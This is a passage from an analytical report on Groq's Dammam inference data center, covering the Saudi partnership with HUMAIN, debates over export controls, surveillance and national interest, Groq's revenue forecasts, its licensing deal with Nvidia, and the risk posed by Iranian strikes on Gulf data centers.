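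This risk is much smaller because the Dammam site does not train models. A Chinese lab could not use it to build a frontier model, and would gain little from querying open models that it could run in China. The theft of model weights, another danger that Patel and colleagues discussed, also matters less when the weights are already public. But inference can be dangerous too. The 2026 rule covers running advanced models as well as training them, and BIS cited cyber-espionage and disinformation among its reasons. A customer could also collect a model's answers and use them to train another model elsewhere. The remaining risk depends largely on which models GroqCloud offers.

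### A strategic resource under a foreign monarchy

Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that building AI infrastructure in the Gulf could give its rulers leverage over the United States. He was writing about the region, not about Groq. A host government can threaten to close a data center, raise the price of power or demand access, and the owner cannot easily move the building.

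*From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025), a Middle East Institute report with funding from the General Catalyst Institute, gives the best-developed reply to the critics. Mohammed Soliman argues that the two sides depend on each other, since the Gulf needs American chips and expertise while the United States needs Gulf energy and capital. He wants a formal agreement between them and expects the region's data centers to extend American influence into Africa and South Asia. However, he also writes that compute "multiplies power for whoever controls it", and if that is true, the critics are right to ask how much control the host government gets.

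Soliman adds that American chips would keep Chinese suppliers out of the Gulf, as do Patel and colleagues. But they also say that China could not yet export AI chips in the quantities the region wanted. That weakens the case for making concessions in 2025, because the Saudis had few alternatives and would probably have accepted strict conditions. Soliman answers that China may catch up within a few years, so the United States should secure these customers while it can. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly Huawei can expand production.

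Closing a site as small as the first Dammam installation would hardly have affected the United States, but the Saudis had leverage over Groq because it depended on their payments.

### Surveillance and human rights

In 2021 Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups asked Google to halt its plans for a cloud region in Saudi Arabia. They feared the government would get hold of personal data and use it against dissidents. Saudi agents had already recruited Twitter employees to look up the government's critics. The groups wrote about Google several years before the Dammam site opened, but their argument applies to any company that processes private messages in the kingdom.

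Restricting a site to inference, which means running finished models, does not prevent automated surveillance, because transcribing calls, translating messages and flagging certain opinions are all inference. Ross's target of 25 million tokens per second, if it applied to Dammam, would come to about 60,000 tokens a day for each of Saudi Arabia's roughly 35 million residents. That capacity would be sufficient for such surveillance, since most people write or say less than that in a day. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the site this way, and the government could do the same work on other hardware.

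Defenders of the Gulf data centers have said less about possible human rights abuses by the host governments than about China. Patel and colleagues recommend checking customers' identities, but this doesn't help if the host government is the customer of concern. The conditions that the Commerce Department announced for HUMAIN covered security and reporting but not human rights, even though in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had named mass surveillance as a danger of advanced AI. Groq operated the Dammam site and could in principle have refused a request from the Saudi government, but that government was behind Groq's largest known contract.

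### Building abroad instead of at home

Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, objected in May 2025 that the Gulf deals would take scarce chips away from American developers. Their criticism was also about the region's large orders, not Groq.

Patel and colleagues defended the Gulf data centers. They argued that American data centers were running short of power and that Gulf sites would largely serve American companies. They said Gulf money would also pay for construction in the United States, citing a $20 billion pledge by the Saudi developer DataVolt. The Biden administration had accepted part of this reasoning in its Diffusion Rule, which allowed approved American companies to keep up to half of their computing power abroad. Soliman estimated that the Gulf could account for 5 to 10 percent of new AI processors worldwide over the next decade.

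Who is right about Gulf data centers depends on whether American companies are short of electricity or chips. If they have chips but lack the electricity to run them, a data center in the Gulf adds to total computing capacity. If chips are the shortage, every GPU sent to Riyadh leaves one fewer for use in the United States. A pledge to invest in the United States does not settle the question, because money can't immediately produce more chips or electricity.

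The objection is weak for the first Dammam installation because its LPUs did not compete with GPUs for scarce memory. Groq might not have built those 19,000 chips without Saudi money.

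## What became of the project, March 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025 Groq gained a new Saudi customer, HUMAIN, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched that month to build data centers and AI models. HUMAIN absorbed Groq's original partner, Aramco Digital, according to Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, had presented the Dammam site with Ross in February. Groq announced that it was now "an official inference provider" for HUMAIN. That wording allowed for other providers, and HUMAIN soon appointed some.

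In the same announcement, Groq described the existing Dammam data center as part of the $1.5 billion commitment, although in February it had said the money was for expansion. If the total also covered the first installation, which Ross had priced at nine figures, Groq could expect between $100 million and $1 billion less for new capacity.

In August HUMAIN began offering two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, on Groq's chips. OpenAI had released the weights of both for anyone to download. HUMAIN said the models would run in its "sovereign data centers" under Saudi data rules (w.media, *HUMAIN's sovereign data centers and Groq to deliver OpenAI'S new models*, 2025). But later that month, Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that HUMAIN had only just broken ground on its first data centers, in Riyadh and Dammam, and planned to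 open them in 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each. The OpenAI models therefore almost certainly ran on the LPUs already in Dammam. At one byte per weight, the larger model would fill more than 520 of them, so the original 19,000 could hold at most 36 copies.

Amin told Semafor that HUMAIN had sold all the capacity in its data centers, including those under construction. The inference service it ran with Groq had users in more than 130 countries, and only about 1 percent of HUMAIN's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia. These figures come from HUMAIN itself, but they support Ross's view that the kingdom could export compute. They also suggest that domestic demand for data sovereignty was a small part of the business, although a single ministry could use more computing power than thousands of small customers.

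Reports that HUMAIN planned in late 2025 to triple its Groq capacity have no clear first-hand source. The closest is Amin's remark to Semafor that he wanted to expand the partnership, but he didn't say by how much. In October, Groq (2025) announced that HUMAIN had chosen its chips to power HUMAIN One, a voice-controlled system for office work, but gave no capacity figure either. Tripling the first installation would have brought it to 57,000 LPUs drawing about 14 megawatts, less than 1% of the 1.9 gigawatts HUMAIN planned to build by 2030.

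### The revenue forecast

In July 2025, news broke that Groq had cut its revenue forecast for the year from more than $2 billion to about $500 million, months after giving investors the higher figure. A Groq spokesperson told The Information that the company had moved some of the revenue to 2026 because it lacked data center capacity.

TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025) relayed another explanation from the newspaper Business Korea, whose industry sources thought the Saudi contract had probably been delayed. Groq did not confirm this conjecture. According to Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round*, Groq's chief operating officer, when confronted with the revised figures, said there might have been a misunderstanding. That is a weak denial, since a company spokesperson had acknowledged moving revenue to the following year.

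The two explanations are compatible, because Groq's Saudi contract would have been late if the company could not find data center space in the country. TrendForce also cited The Information's report that the kingdom had started importing chips from Nvidia and AMD, which increased competition for space in the region.

Groq's forecast fell by $1.5 billion, the same amount as the Saudi commitment, but some Saudi revenue must have remained in it. Groq had told investors to expect about $500 million from its Saudi contracts in 2025, roughly the entire revised forecast. If the original forecast included all $1.5 billion, about $1 billion of the cut was Saudi revenue that had slipped, and the other $500 million came from other business.

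Groq cannot have expected to recover all the missing revenue in 2026, because its forecast for that year was $1.2 billion, less than the $1.5 billion it had cut from its 2025 forecast. It forecast $1.9 billion for 2027, so it now expected to need at least two more years to reach the revenue it had first predicted for 2025. Even so, investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September 2025, up from $2.8 billion a year earlier.

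### The agreement with Nvidia

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license to its inference technology. Ross would join Nvidia to develop the technology further, along with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other employees. Simon Edwards became Groq's chief executive, and GroqCloud was to continue without interruption.

The widely reported price of $20 billion came from Alex Davis, a Groq investor and head of the investment firm Disruptive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* gives a lower figure of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. The $3 billion difference might be pay for the employees who moved, which accounting rules can treat separately from the purchase price, but neither company has explained it. In April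 2026 Nvidia still owed nearly all of the $4 billion, according to its quarterly accounts (NVIDIA, 2026).

In its annual report, Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion and recorded another $14.4 billion as goodwill, mainly for the workforce and the future development of the technology. Goodwill therefore made up about 85 percent of the recorded value.

Nvidia bought no customer contracts, existing products or shares, so Groq kept its contracts with Saudi customers and any LPUs it owned in Dammam. The site could keep running, but most of the people who had designed its chips now worked for Nvidia.

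The loss of those people mattered more for expansion than for daily operations. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a new inference processor based on Groq's technology, so a Saudi buyer who wanted the latest LPU would now have to go to Nvidia. Another manufacturer could in principle license the same technology, but US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued in a letter to Nvidia's chief executive that the license had lost much of its value to other companies because Nvidia had hired Groq's key employees (Warren and Blumenthal, 2026). They also cited a report that OpenAI's talks with Groq about using its chips ended after the Nvidia deal.

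In an interview for *Nvidia's Groq bet* (Goldman, 2025), the analyst Karl Freund compared the agreement to Meta's purchase of Instagram. He thought Nvidia wanted to keep an alternative to its products from competing with them. If so, Nvidia made the deal partly to limit the choices of buyers such as HUMAIN. The deal could still help those buyers, since Nvidia has far more money than Groq to manufacture and support the chips. But they could no longer use Groq's next chip as leverage when negotiating with Nvidia.

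By then HUMAIN had also signed agreements with AMD and Qualcomm (Fortune, 2025). In November 2025 Amazon announced a large site in Riyadh with HUMAIN (*AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure*, 2025). On the same day HUMAIN (2025) announced its biggest plan for Nvidia chips. The table compares these plans with the first Groq installation.

| Supplier | Installed or planned by the end of 2025 |
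|---|---|
| Groq | 19,000 LPUs installed, drawing an estimated 5 MW |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW for inference, starting in 2026 |
| AMD | 500 MW within five years |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to 150,000 accelerators in Riyadh |
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the US over three years |

The plans overlapped, because the Amazon site would use Nvidia GPUs as well as Amazon's own chips. Most were targets rather than finished capacity. Still, Groq was already a minor supplier to HUMAIN before Ross left, and Qualcomm's plan alone was about 40 times the size of the first Groq installation. HUMAIN did not have to depend entirely on Nvidia, but it still needed US export licenses because every supplier in the table was American.

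### Groq without Ross

After the agreement, Groq turned from designing chips toward selling computing power. In May 2026 it was asking existing investors to fund what it called "Groq 2.0", according to Reuters' *Groq targets $650 million fundraise after Nvidia licensing deal, Axios reports* (2026). It raised $650 million in June and another $350 million in August. Crowdfund Insider's *Groq Valuation Halves to $3.5bn in $350m Funding Round* (2026) reported that the August round valued the company at $3.5 billion, about half its $6.9 billion valuation in September 2025.

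The lower valuation applied to what remained of Groq after the Nvidia deal, mainly a cloud business that had lost its founder and much of its engineering team. The drop does not mean investors had lost half their money, because they had already received payouts from the deal, which was worth about $17 billion to Groq before tax and other costs.

Disruptive led Groq's $350 million Series A in August, which valued the company at $3.5 billion, and Nvidia took part (Dina, 2026). Davis, who had disclosed the $20 billion figure, was by then Groq's executive chairman. The money would help Groq serve customers who wanted clusters of Nvidia hardware for training as well as inference (Groq, 2026). Nvidia, the dominant chipmaker, was now both a licensee and a shareholder of Groq, ten years after Ross founded the company to widen access to fast AI chips.

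Switching to Nvidia hardware would also raise the security risk at Dammam, because GPUs can train models and are worth smuggling. Groq has not announced plans to install any there.

In August Groq had 54 megawatts of capacity across 13 data centers and expected more than 200 megawatts in 2027. If Dammam still drew about 5 megawatts, it accounted for roughly 9 percent of the August total. That is far below the 20 to 40 percent of on-demand service that Groq had planned for Saudi Arabia, although power is an imperfect measure of output.

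The traffic figures also suggest that Groq missed its more ambitious goals. In June it reported processing trillions of tokens each week across its whole network (Groq, 2026). Ross's target of 25 million tokens per second by March 2025 would have come to about 15 trillion a week at full use:

25 million tokens per second × 604,800 seconds per week ≈ 15 trillion tokens per week

Groq's "trillions" of tokens a week might have been as many as 15 trillion, and capacity can exceed traffic, so this does not prove that it missed the target. But the company was almost certainly far short of the later goal of one billion tokens per second, or about 605 trillion a week.

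### The Iranian strikes

From 1 March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the backup sites meant to keep customers' services running also failed. A further attack was claimed in July. The strikes showed that a third country could destroy American chips in the Gulf, whereas the critics discussed earlier had mostly worried about what Gulf governments or Chinese companies might do with them.

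Cloud companies usually protect customers by keeping copies of their services in several nearby data centers. This works well against a fire or a power failure, which rarely affects more than one building. If two sites each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If the failures come from attacks, and half the attacks that hit one site also hit the other, the chance is 1 in 200. Backups in another country are safer only if that country is out of range of the same missiles and drones.

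The strikes hit Amazon's sites, and no known report describes an attack on Groq's data center in Dammam. In June, more than three months after the first strikes, Groq still listed the Middle East as a region where it operated. Dammam is still exposed because it lies about 50 kilometers from Bahrain's capital and roughly 250 kilometers from the Iranian coast.

Groq's foreign customers would probably cope fairly well with the loss of the site. An open model has the same weights everywhere, so GroqCloud could send their requests to Helsinki or North America if those sites had spare chips. A Saudi ministry that must keep its data in the country could not use those backups. It would need a second site inside the kingdom, such as HUMAIN's in Riyadh, and software prepared for the chips there.

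Whether Gulf sites are still worth building depends partly on how likely the owner thinks another attack is. Cheap Saudi power saved about $438 a year on the $30,000 accelerator in the earlier example. A 1.5 percent yearly chance of losing the chip would cancel that saving, and ordinary property insurance usually excludes war. But if building in the Gulf lets the owner start a year earlier, the gain is $6,000 to $10,000 per chip, which would justify a much larger risk. The strikes badly weakened the case for building in the Gulf to save money on power, but did less harm to the case for building there because power is available.

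That calculation covers only hardware. A hospital or bank that loses its AI service for a week may lose far more than the price of the chips, and a government might not want to rely on a site that needs air defenses. The Gulf now looks better suited to work that can move elsewhere in an emergency than to services a country cannot do without. Some customers evidently still accept the risk, since HUMAIN kept signing deals with American companies after the attacks.

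### HUMAIN's deals in 2026 and the state of the Dammam site

In October 2026 HUMAIN and Nvidia announced plans for up to 84 megawatts of new capacity, or about 27,000 GPUs. Installation was to begin in the last quarter of the year with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips and continue in 2027 with its newer Vera Rubin systems, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The announcement gave no contract value. The unnamed US customer mentioned earlier was to take 50 megawatts, about 60 percent of the total. This is close to the export business Ross had described, but it uses Nvidia's GPUs instead of Groq's chips.

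AMD's systems also went into service in Saudi Arabia. AMD, HUMAIN and the network equipment maker Cisco planned up to 250 megawatts more, with the first due online in the second half of 2027. HUMAIN offers these GPUs for both training and inference. In 2026 it also made a deal with Together AI, an American company that, like Groq, sells access to open models over the internet.

The new Nvidia and AMD plans total up to 334 megawatts, nearly 70 times the estimated power of the first Groq installation. Much of this capacity did not yet exist in December 2026, and HUMAIN may not build all of it, but Saudi Arabia was getting American compute largely without Groq.

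The Dammam site was probably still running. In August Groq again counted the Middle East among its data center regions, and Dammam is its only publicly known site there. Groq did not say how many LPUs the site contained or whether it had expanded beyond the original 19,000. HUMAIN's own data center in Dammam appears to be a separate project, so new capacity in the city is not necessarily Groq's.

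It is also unclear how much of the $1.5 billion Saudi Arabia paid. The best indication is that Groq expected $500 million in 2025, but neither side has confirmed that this money arrived. Neither has announced that the rest of the commitment was canceled, postponed or transferred to other suppliers.
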